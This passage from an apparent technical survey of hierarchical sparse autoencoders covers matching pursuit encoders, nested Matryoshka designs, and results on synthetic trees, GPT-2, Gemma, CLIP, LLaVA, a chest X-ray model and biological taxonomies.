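Tree designs determine during training which latents refine which others. Another approach keeps the dictionary flat and uses matching pursuit, a signal-processing method that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, as the encoder. It chooses latents one at a time, fitting each to the part of the activation vector that earlier latents left unexplained. If a general concept accounts for most of the vector, its latent should come first, and later latents should add the details.

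### Three steps on a small vector

Matching pursuit starts with the whole input as the remainder and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the dot product of the remainder with every direction in the dictionary.
2. Choose the direction with the largest product, and use that product as the latent's activation.
3. Subtract the activation times the direction from the remainder.

Suppose the input is (4, 3, 1) and the dictionary has three unit vectors, u = (1, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0) and w = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The dot product of v and w is 0.6, and u is orthogonal to both.

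| Step | Product with u | Product with v | Product with w | Choice | New remainder | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.6 | u | (0, 3, 1) | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2.6 | v | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | w | (0, −0.48, 0.36) | 0.36 |

An encoder that computed all three activations at once from the original input, using the same directions, would get 4, 3 and 2.6. It would count the overlap between v and w twice and have a squared error of 3.6. Ordinary SAEs reduce this double counting by learning encoder directions that differ from the decoder directions.

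Each new remainder is at right angles to the direction just removed. If r is the old remainder and d the chosen direction, the new remainder is r − (d · r)d, and its product with d is

d · r − (d · r)(d · d) = 0

because d has length one. The guarantee covers only the latest choice. After step 3, the remainder is at right angles to w but has a product of −0.48 with v, because step 2 gave v too much and step 3 brought some of the same direction back. A more expensive variant, orthogonal matching pursuit, refits all the activations after every choice. Here it would give v 2.25 and w 1.25 and leave no error.

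### From the algorithm to an autoencoder

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built this procedure into an SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Their encoder has no separate weights and instead subtracts the constant vector from the input, then runs matching pursuit with the decoder directions. Training lowers the squared error of the reconstruction. An ordinary encoder can only test an activation vector against one fixed direction per latent, but in a matching pursuit SAE, whether a latent fires also depends on what the earlier steps removed. The encoder can therefore detect features that no single direction picks out of the original vector.

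Each step can only lower the error or leave it unchanged. Costa and colleagues also cite the original proof that, with enough steps, the reconstruction gets as close to the input as the dictionary allows. That proof assumes activations can be negative, in which case a fourth step in the example could subtract 0.48 of v. The SAE instead chooses the largest signed product, which is zero at that point, so the error stays at 0.36 however many steps follow.

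The design is meant for a geometry that Costa and colleagues call conditional orthogonality. SAEs usually assume that all feature directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Conditional orthogonality assigns every direction to a level of a hierarchy and requires

dᵢ · dⱼ = 0 whenever i and j are on different levels

This definition allows directions on the same level to overlap by any amount. It comes from Park and colleagues' finding that the refinement from a parent to a child is perpendicular to the parent. For example, the "mammal" and "bird" refinements can share a component with each other, but neither can share one with "animal".

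Taken literally, the definition cannot hold for a large dictionary. Orthogonal levels occupy orthogonal subspaces, whose dimensions cannot add up to more than the dimension of the activation vector. Once the general latents span the whole space, no dimensions are left for specific ones. The condition can still hold approximately among the few latents active on one input.

Matching pursuit does not enforce the condition either. After each choice, the remainder is at right angles to the chosen direction, but the next direction chosen can still overlap with it, as w does with v in the example. A child could overlap with its parent in the same way. The procedure only makes this less likely, because the part of the child's direction shared with the parent no longer matches anything in the remainder.

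### The synthetic tree

Costa and colleagues tested the design on the 20-feature tree that Bussmann and colleagues used. Its top level has eight features without children and three parents with three children each. Every input contains exactly one top-level feature. When that feature is a parent, one of its children appears with it 60% of the time, so the average L0 is 1.36. Feature strengths average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The researchers began with all feature directions at right angles, then tilted those on the same level towards each other, up to a similarity of 0.9.

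They compared four designs by how closely the overlaps among the learned directions matched the true ones, within levels and across levels.

| Design | Across levels | Within a level |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with an L1 penalty | children contain their parents | partly correct |
| BatchTopK | children contain their parents | partly correct |
| Matryoshka | often correct | overlap lost, some siblings negatively related |
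| Matching pursuit | correct up to a similarity of 0.3 | correct up to a similarity of 0.3 |

The matching pursuit SAE recovered the dictionary and the activations exactly at similarities of 0 and 0.3, but only partly at 0.6. At 0.9 every design did badly. The matching pursuit SAE still separated the levels, but it represented each family of nearly identical children with a single latent. The negative relations between siblings in the Matryoshka SAE are the same error that hedging produces.

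Two of the four Matryoshka runs shown at zero similarity failed completely. Costa and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps, compared with 40,000 in Bussmann and colleagues' version, so short training may explain part of the failure. The other SAEs also had to reach an L0 of 1.36, while the matching pursuit encoder could use as many latents as an input needed. It ran until the remainder was shorter than 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing.

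### Image models and TinyStories

Costa and colleagues took real activations from the final layers of four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2. They trained dictionaries with 25 latents per activation dimension for 50 passes through the ImageNet training set. The matching pursuit SAE explained more variance than the ordinary designs at comparable sparsity on all four models. They did not include a Matryoshka SAE in this comparison.

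They also measured how much a direction can overlap in total with a group of others. Matching pursuit dictionaries had more overlap than ordinary ones across the whole dictionary, but less among the latents active on the same input. A matching pursuit dictionary can hold near-duplicates because choosing one removes the reason to choose the other. The same pattern appeared in a small test on the TinyStories model, at an L0 of 100.

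Matching pursuit SAEs have the practical advantage that users can change the number of active latents after training. When Costa and colleagues allowed more active latents than in training, the error rose for TopK SAEs but kept falling for matching pursuit SAEs. On TinyStories, this flexibility appeared only after enough training, and versions from early in training stopped improving after a certain number of selection steps.

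CLIP places images and captions in one space, and ordinary SAEs trained on both tend to learn latents that respond only to images or only to text. With five active latents per input, the matching pursuit SAE had many latents that responded to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that the first steps remove whatever is specific to images or to text, so that later steps find the shared content. If so, the method finds the general concept last, rather than choosing a parent first and then its refinements.

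A companion paper by the same group, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), examines the order of choices on images of handwritten digits. The SAEs had 1,000 latents, with ten active per image. The matching pursuit SAE first chose latents that looked like whole, idealised digits, then corrected them with pen-stroke latents. The paper calls this a coarse-to-fine hierarchy. But the whole-digit latents had large activations and tended to fire slightly less often than the pen-stroke latents, whereas a parent in a concept hierarchy occurs at least as often as its children. The order of choices follows how much of the image a latent accounts for rather than how general it is.

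### Results on language models

Cao and colleagues included matching pursuit SAEs in their comparison on GPT-2 Small. They capped the number of active latents on each token and reported the resulting average L0. The matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance and had the best downstream loss of all the designs, but they did significantly worse on absorption and splitting than plain TopK SAEs, which have no mechanism for hierarchy. Their decoder directions were also more similar to each other, and a language model's descriptions predicted their activations less well, especially at high L0.

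In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin reported the same pattern on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs had about 32,000 latents and an L0 of 85 or 265, and were trained on 300 million tokens. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction and Matryoshka SAEs the worst, but Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, where matching pursuit was much worse than BatchTopK. Matching pursuit also came last on a set of more than 140 sparse-probing tasks, whether the probes used one latent or 16. Chanin trained only a few SAEs and does not call the analysis rigorous, but the two studies agree on every measure they share, despite using different language models and different ordinary SAEs.

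Unlike the design that Costa and colleagues analysed, Chanin's SAEs had decoder directions whose lengths started at one but could change. At the lower L0 the directions became shorter, so subtracting one no longer left a remainder at right angles to it. If a direction has length 0.9, its dot product with the remainder after the subtraction is about 19% of what it was before.

### Why the synthetic tree and GPT-2 disagree

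The number of steps can determine which dictionary has the lower error. In the worked example, the absorbing dictionary has latents for p and p + c. Suppose the parent has strength 1.6 and the child 1.4 on some input.

| Steps allowed | Squared error, faithful dictionary | Squared error, absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0.01 |

If the encoder takes only one step, the combined latent is far better. With two steps, the faithful dictionary reconstructs the input exactly, while the absorbing one cannot correct for the unequal strengths without a negative activation. On the synthetic tree, strengths vary and the encoder can take as many steps as it needs, so training should favor the faithful dictionary. But a token in GPT-2 probably contains more features than the cap on steps allows, and a latent that covers two of them at once saves a step.

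The absorbing dictionary is also easier to learn with matching pursuit than with an ordinary SAE. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latent must learn the encoder direction p − c to stay inactive when the child is present. Matching pursuit needs no such adjustment. When the input is p + c, with both features at strength 1, its inner product is 1.41 with the combined direction and 1 with the parent direction, so the encoder chooses the combined latent and no residual is left for the parent latent to reconstruct.

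A cap on steps cannot be the whole explanation, because in some of Chanin's runs the encoder stopped once the remainder was small enough, after an average of about 85 of the 300 steps allowed. In those runs, the order of choices may matter. In the first-letter test, the "short" latent, which contained part of the S direction, fired far more strongly than the S latent. If a matching pursuit SAE learned similar directions, it would choose "short" first and subtract the S component along with it, so little would remain to activate the S latent. On the synthetic tree, the order makes no difference because parents and children are about equally strong and at right angles.

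The tree also lacks superposition, since its 20 features fit into 20 dimensions. The synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has far more features than dimensions, and each feature overlaps with its closest neighbour by about 0.15 on average. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. On the benchmark, the matching pursuit SAE used these accidental overlaps to improve its reconstruction without learning the features themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that a more flexible encoder can easily overfit, which may be why the simple linear encoder is so hard to beat.

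Two separate tests on the synthetic tree, one capping the number of steps and one using more features than dimensions, would show how much each difference contributes. Whatever the results, a latent can be chosen first on one token and tenth on another, so the dictionary doesn't record which latents are parents and which are their children, and a researcher still has to search for the pairs afterwards.

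### What one-at-a-time encoding costs

Every step compares the remainder with the whole dictionary, which takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder. With 32,768 latents and Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors of 2,304 numbers, that is about 75 million multiplications per step, or 6.4 billion per token at 85 steps. The steps also have to run one after another, which makes poor use of a GPU's parallelism.

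Chanin's ordinary SAEs trained in about two hours on one Nvidia H100. Matching pursuit SAEs took about 24 hours with a limit on the number of steps, and could take more than 100 hours without one. A version that always runs 85 steps trained more than three times as fast as the version with a limit and reconstructed slightly better, so Chanin recommends it to anyone who uses the design. None of the runs had dead latents, even without an auxiliary loss. The SCR and TPP tests were too slow to run because they are designed for a fast encoder.

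The encoder could update its scores without a full pass if it stored the inner products between all pairs of decoder directions. For 32,768 latents, that table would have about a billion entries, and it would change whenever training changes the decoder.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses only the first step of matching pursuit. Its matched filter SAE scores every latent by how well that latent alone would fit the input, and never computes a remainder. It therefore takes as little compute as a TopK SAE of the same width, but a later choice cannot depend on an earlier one. Chanin instead suggests combining it with the Matryoshka loss, so that the loss on a short prefix would still penalize the encoder for skipping a parent latent.

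## Do hierarchical dictionaries work for images?

Most of the evidence so far comes from language models, but image models also turn their inputs into activation vectors, so researchers can train the same kinds of SAE on them. Much of this work uses CLIP, a model trained to map images and captions into one vector space, with matching pairs close together and mismatched pairs farther apart. A common version, ViT-L/14, represents each image as a single vector of 768 numbers.

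### Two designs with one name

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, arrived at a "Matryoshka SAE" independently of Nabeshima and of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda. They chose the same name for a different design. The language-model version nests prefixes of the dictionary, while the CLIP version nests the number of active latents. Its encoder scores every latent once. TopK then runs several times with growing budgets, and each run keeps the strongest latents wherever they sit in the dictionary. The loss is

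Σ αᵢ‖x − x̂ᵢ‖², summed over the budgets kᵢ

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the kᵢ strongest latents and αᵢ is the weight of that budget. With 6,144 latents, the budgets start at 64 and roughly double until they cover the whole dictionary. Uniform weighting counts every budget equally, and reverse weighting gives the smallest budget the most weight. After training, a user can apply any budget or none at all, in which case every latent with a positive activation fires.

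Zaigrajew and colleagues expect small budgets to capture coarse concepts and larger ones to add detail. The worked example shows that the loss does not guarantee this. Suppose each kind of nesting uses sizes of one and two latents. The table gives each dictionary's nested loss.

| What the loss nests | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes of one and two latents | 0.1 | 0.2 |
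| Budgets of one and two active latents | 0.1 | 0 |

When parent and child occur together, the strongest latent of the faithful dictionary recovers only half of the input, while the absorbing dictionary has a combined latent that recovers all of it. Nesting by budget therefore favors absorption. Like the proposal to build prefixes from active latents only, it does not penalize a parent latent for staying inactive. In practice the pressure toward absorption may be weak, since the published budgets start at 64 and the largest ones impose almost no limit.

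With nesting by budget, a user can keep only the 100 strongest latents for an image and still get a reasonable reconstruction. But a latent can be among the strongest on one image and among the weakest on the next, so the dictionary has no fixed order from general to specific. Prefix nesting fixes an order and penalizes holes in early latents, but it doesn't train the SAE to work at several levels of sparsity.

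### Reconstruction and sparsity

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their SAEs on CLIP vectors for the images in CC3M, a set of captioned web pictures, and tested them on ImageNet. They measured sparsity as the share of latents that are zero. The table converts this share into the number of active latents for dictionaries of 6,144 latents.

| Design | Latents at zero | Active latents implied | Variance unexplained |
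|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, strong penalty (0.03) | 92.0% | 492 | 18.5% |
| ReLU, weak penalty (0.003) | 64.9% | 2,157 | 0.4% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 95.0% | 307 | 17.2% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 90.0% | 614 | 1.1% |
| Nested budgets, reverse weighting | 82.9% | 1,051 | 0.7% |
| Nested budgets, uniform weighting | 74.8% | 1,548 | 0.2% |

The nested SAEs use far fewer active latents than the weakly penalized ReLU SAE and reconstruct about as well. The comparison with TopK is harder to interpret. An SAE limited to k = 64 cannot have 307 active latents, so the evaluation apparently dropped the limit. If so, the TopK SAEs ran under conditions they had not trained for, while the nested SAEs had trained with budgets up to the full dictionary.

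The nested SAEs are also less sparse than the percentages suggest. With reverse weighting, an average image activates more than 768 latents, the number of dimensions in its vector. At four times the width, the share of latents at zero rises to 92.7%, but the number of active latents also rises, to about 1,800. Anyone who wants to read the code for one image has to leave out some of the active latents.

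When Grandien and colleagues allowed every design exactly 64 active latents, the advantage over TopK disappeared. On CLIP, nested budgets left 11.2% of the variance unexplained, nested prefixes 10.7% and plain TopK 11.0%. On the image model DINOv2 and on image patches inside Google's Gemma 4, plain TopK reconstructed better than either kind of nesting.

Nested budgets seem to help when the input differs from the training data. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran their image-trained SAEs on CLIP's caption vectors, the TopK SAE with k = 256 left 37% of the variance unexplained, and the reverse-weighted nested SAE left 6%. A ReLU SAE with the weak penalty left 4%, so avoiding a fixed cap may matter more than nesting. The nested SAEs had 4 and 22 dead latents, compared with 296 for TopK at k = 256, although none of these SAEs used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents.

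### Names, image search and bias

CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so naming latents takes little compute. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared each decoder direction with CLIP's vectors for common words from image captions. They accepted a name if its cosine similarity with the latent was above 0.42 and at least twice that of the next-best word, with only one name allowed per latent. In the reverse-weighted SAE, 140 of 6,144 latents received names, including ones for smiles, hearts and groups of three. The TopK SAE with k = 64 had 238 named latents, and the weakly penalized ReLU SAE had 29.

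This filter tends to exclude general concepts. A latent for dogs might match the names of several breeds about equally well and so fail the requirement for one clearly best match. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that similar top words can indicate a broader category. The number of named latents is therefore weak evidence of whether the dictionary contains parent latents.

One image search started from a photograph of an Irish police car, with the latent for "germany" raised from 0.3 to 20 and then 30. The original photograph remained the best match, but a German police car became the second-best. These settings are extreme, since activations above 15 occurred only 21 times in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The example shows that a user can edit a search through a named concept, but it is only one query.

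They also used the latents to probe a gender classifier trained on CLIP vectors of celebrity photographs, with an F1 score of about 0.99. Raising the latents for beards or glasses moved its prediction towards male, and raising the one for blonde hair moved it towards female. The distribution of these latents over the test photographs showed the same associations, but the edits used only one example of each gender. Beards are in fact linked to men in these photographs, so the links with glasses and hair colour are better evidence that the classifier uses a shortcut. This analysis doesn't depend on a hierarchy, because an ordinary SAE with the same three latents could be used in the same way.

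### Prefix nesting in vision-language models

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) applies the prefix-nested design of Bussmann and colleagues to CLIP, with four prefixes and an L0 of about 20. It scores each latent by the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by a separate image model, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the latent strongly. A latent that fires only on koalas scores high, while one that fires on both phones and rulers scores low.

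A user study compared the score with human judgment. In each of 1,000 questions, participants saw the top images of two latents and chose the more focused set. The majority choice matched the score 79% of the time, but only 56% of the time when the two latents' scores differed by less than 0.1.

On CLIP's final layer, with as many latents as CLIP has dimensions, the best latent scored 0.82 in the nested SAE and 0.57 in the ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The average scores were much closer, at 0.16 and 0.12. At 64 times that width, both averages were 0.13. The nested SAEs usually explained less variance, but the gap narrowed from 3.3 percentage points at the smallest width to 0.9 at the largest.

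A high score is not always a good sign for a hierarchical dictionary, because a general latent, such as one for animals, fires on widely different images and so scores low. Grandien and colleagues use nearly the same score to measure how specific a concept is. When they applied it to the ImageNet class tree, with perfect class labels in place of latents, the parent scored lower than its child in 94% of the links. An SAE could therefore raise its average score by losing its general latents, which is the failure that nesting is meant to prevent.

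Pach and colleagues also attached a nested SAE to LLaVA, a chatbot that sees images through CLIP. Raising a latent for pencils turned a requested love poem into a poem about pencils, and setting latents for knives or laptops to negative values made the chatbot leave those objects out of its descriptions. In a larger test, they raised one latent at a time, asked for a one-word description of the image, and measured how well the word matched the latent's top images. For a blank white image, the similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259, on a scale where random pairs of an image and a class name score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283. The language model did not change. The steering tests used only nested SAEs, so they show that the latents can steer the chatbot but not that nesting improved them.

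### Chest X-rays

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) applies prefix nesting to MAIRA-2, a more specialised model that reads chest X-rays together with clinical text and drafts the findings section of the report. The SAE had 16,384 latents and an L0 of 256, and was trained on 34.7 million activation vectors from a middle layer. It reconstructed activations better than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, the reverse of the usual result on language models.

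An automated interpretability test of nearly every latent used 50 examples to write each description and up to 200 others to score it. Only 288 latents (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level of guessing. The best latents represented useful clinical concepts, such as chest tube placement or a twisted or calcified aorta. But the 61 latents that scored above 0.85 included seven apparent repeats, including two for atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), so nesting evidently did not remove all splitting.

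The figures are low partly because of the method. The describing model saw only text, because Bouzid and colleagues doubted that it could read X-rays reliably. A latent for a visual pattern that the report never mentions would therefore look meaningless. They also scored almost every latent, while many other studies report on a selected subset. They did not score an ordinary SAE for comparison.

Steering was less successful than with LLaVA. They steered with one latent at a time while MAIRA-2 wrote reports for 7,906 studies, and a language model judged the changes. The best latent changed only the intended concept in 11.3% of reports. In about 35% of cases nothing changed. A latent for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) added the effusion but sometimes also atelectasis. A latent for notifying a doctor by telephone added a collapsed lung and a second effusion to one report.

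Latents that fired more often steered better, with a rank correlation of 0.40 among the most interpretable ones. The early latents of a nested dictionary fire most often, so they may be the best candidates for steering. But they are also the most prone to hedging, so steering with them would push a report towards related findings.

### How deep the learned hierarchies go

Grandien and colleagues also compared the hierarchies that the two kinds of nesting produce. They linked a parent to a child if at least 90% of the child's total activation occurred when the parent was also active, then removed small isolated groups and latents with too many children. The table gives the average number of latents that ended up in a hierarchy.

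| Design | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma 4 | CLIP, third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 833 | 854 | 80 |
| Nested prefixes | 1,012 | 428 | 639 | 2 |
| Nested budgets | 3,341 | 1,976 | 2,905 | 1,147 |

Nested budgets gave by far the largest and deepest hierarchies, even though their loss does not protect parents, probably because the large budgets let many related latents fire together. This also produces near-duplicates. About 1,700 of the latents on CLIP each fired together with their closest sibling on more than half of the images where either one fired. Some of the deeper levels may therefore hold slightly different versions of one concept instead of real refinements. Parents were clearly more general than children only between the first and second levels.

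Nested prefixes did worse than plain TopK on this count, and their parents were about as likely to be more specific than their children as less. Grandien and colleagues trained the nested and TopK SAEs without an auxiliary loss, which may have hurt the prefix design. The method also finds no missing parents, because a parent that often stays silent never gets a link. (Matching pursuit SAEs produced no links at all on CLIP, since their similar latents rarely fire together.)

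Some of the hierarchies look sensible. One parent for birds had a child for chickens, which split further into roosters, hens and eggs, although the bird group also included angels. Another parent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These scenes look different, but captions describe them with the word "pool". CLIP learned from captions, so a hierarchy in an image model can come from language.

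Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *SAE++* that nested prefixes reuse the early latents at every later level, so an error in a general concept can spread to specific ones. They train an SAE and its meta-SAE together, as two levels. The latents for "truck" and "jeep" might then share a second-level latent for vehicles. They report that, on Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA, the concept groups were more coherent than in existing SAEs and that steering a whole group changed the models' outputs.

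The joint training rewards first-level directions that a few second-level latents can reconstruct, whereas Levinson's MetaSAEs penalize such directions. If a truck latent absorbs part of the vehicle direction, the second SAE in SAE++ can reconstruct the truck direction more easily, so a neat group at the second level may come from less clean latents at the first.

### Are taxonomies a better test?

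Biologists have already sorted species into a tree, so researchers do not have to guess the hierarchy. In a small test, Pach and colleagues trained a nested SAE with 1,536 latents on iNaturalist, a collection of labelled photographs of living things, and chose prefix sizes to match the levels of its taxonomy. For each latent, they took the 16 images that activated it most and averaged the depth of the most specific group shared by each pair, where a kingdom has depth 1 and a family has depth 5.

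| Block | Latents in block | Intended level | Average depth found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | kingdom (1) | 3.33 |
| 2 | 13 | phylum (2) | 2.92 |
| 3 | 53 | class (3) | 3.85 |
| 4 | 290 | order (4) | 3.86 |
| 5 | 1,177 | family (5) | 4.06 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that the learned hierarchy can align with the human one. The trend is mostly in the right direction but weak. The first block has three latents, enough for one each for animals, plants and fungi, but each latent's top images typically belonged to the same taxonomic class or a narrower group. The measure may make latents look narrower than they are, because a latent that fires on all animals could still fire hardest on 16 birds. The paper also doesn't compare these results with an ordinary SAE, and in any dictionary the latents that fire most often would probably cover broader groups.

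A taxonomy could still be a harder and more informative test than first-letter spelling, where almost every child is rare. Groups high in a taxonomy can have a few large children. If half of the animal photographs show insects, an insect latent takes the place of an animal latent as soon as the insect feature is stronger than the animal feature. Hedging should also be worse, because the best single direction for animals would lean heavily towards insects. A taxonomy also has several levels instead of two.

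But a biological tree records descent, and an image model has no particular reason to organise its concepts that way. The model may represent a whale as more similar to a shark than to a bat. When a latent fails to match a taxon, either the SAE missed the concept or the model never represented it. The first-letter test avoids this ambiguity by counting only words that a probe classifies correctly. The image tests so far have no such step. They measure how similar a latent's images are, or how often two latents fire together, so they cannot detect a bird latent that fails to fire on penguins.
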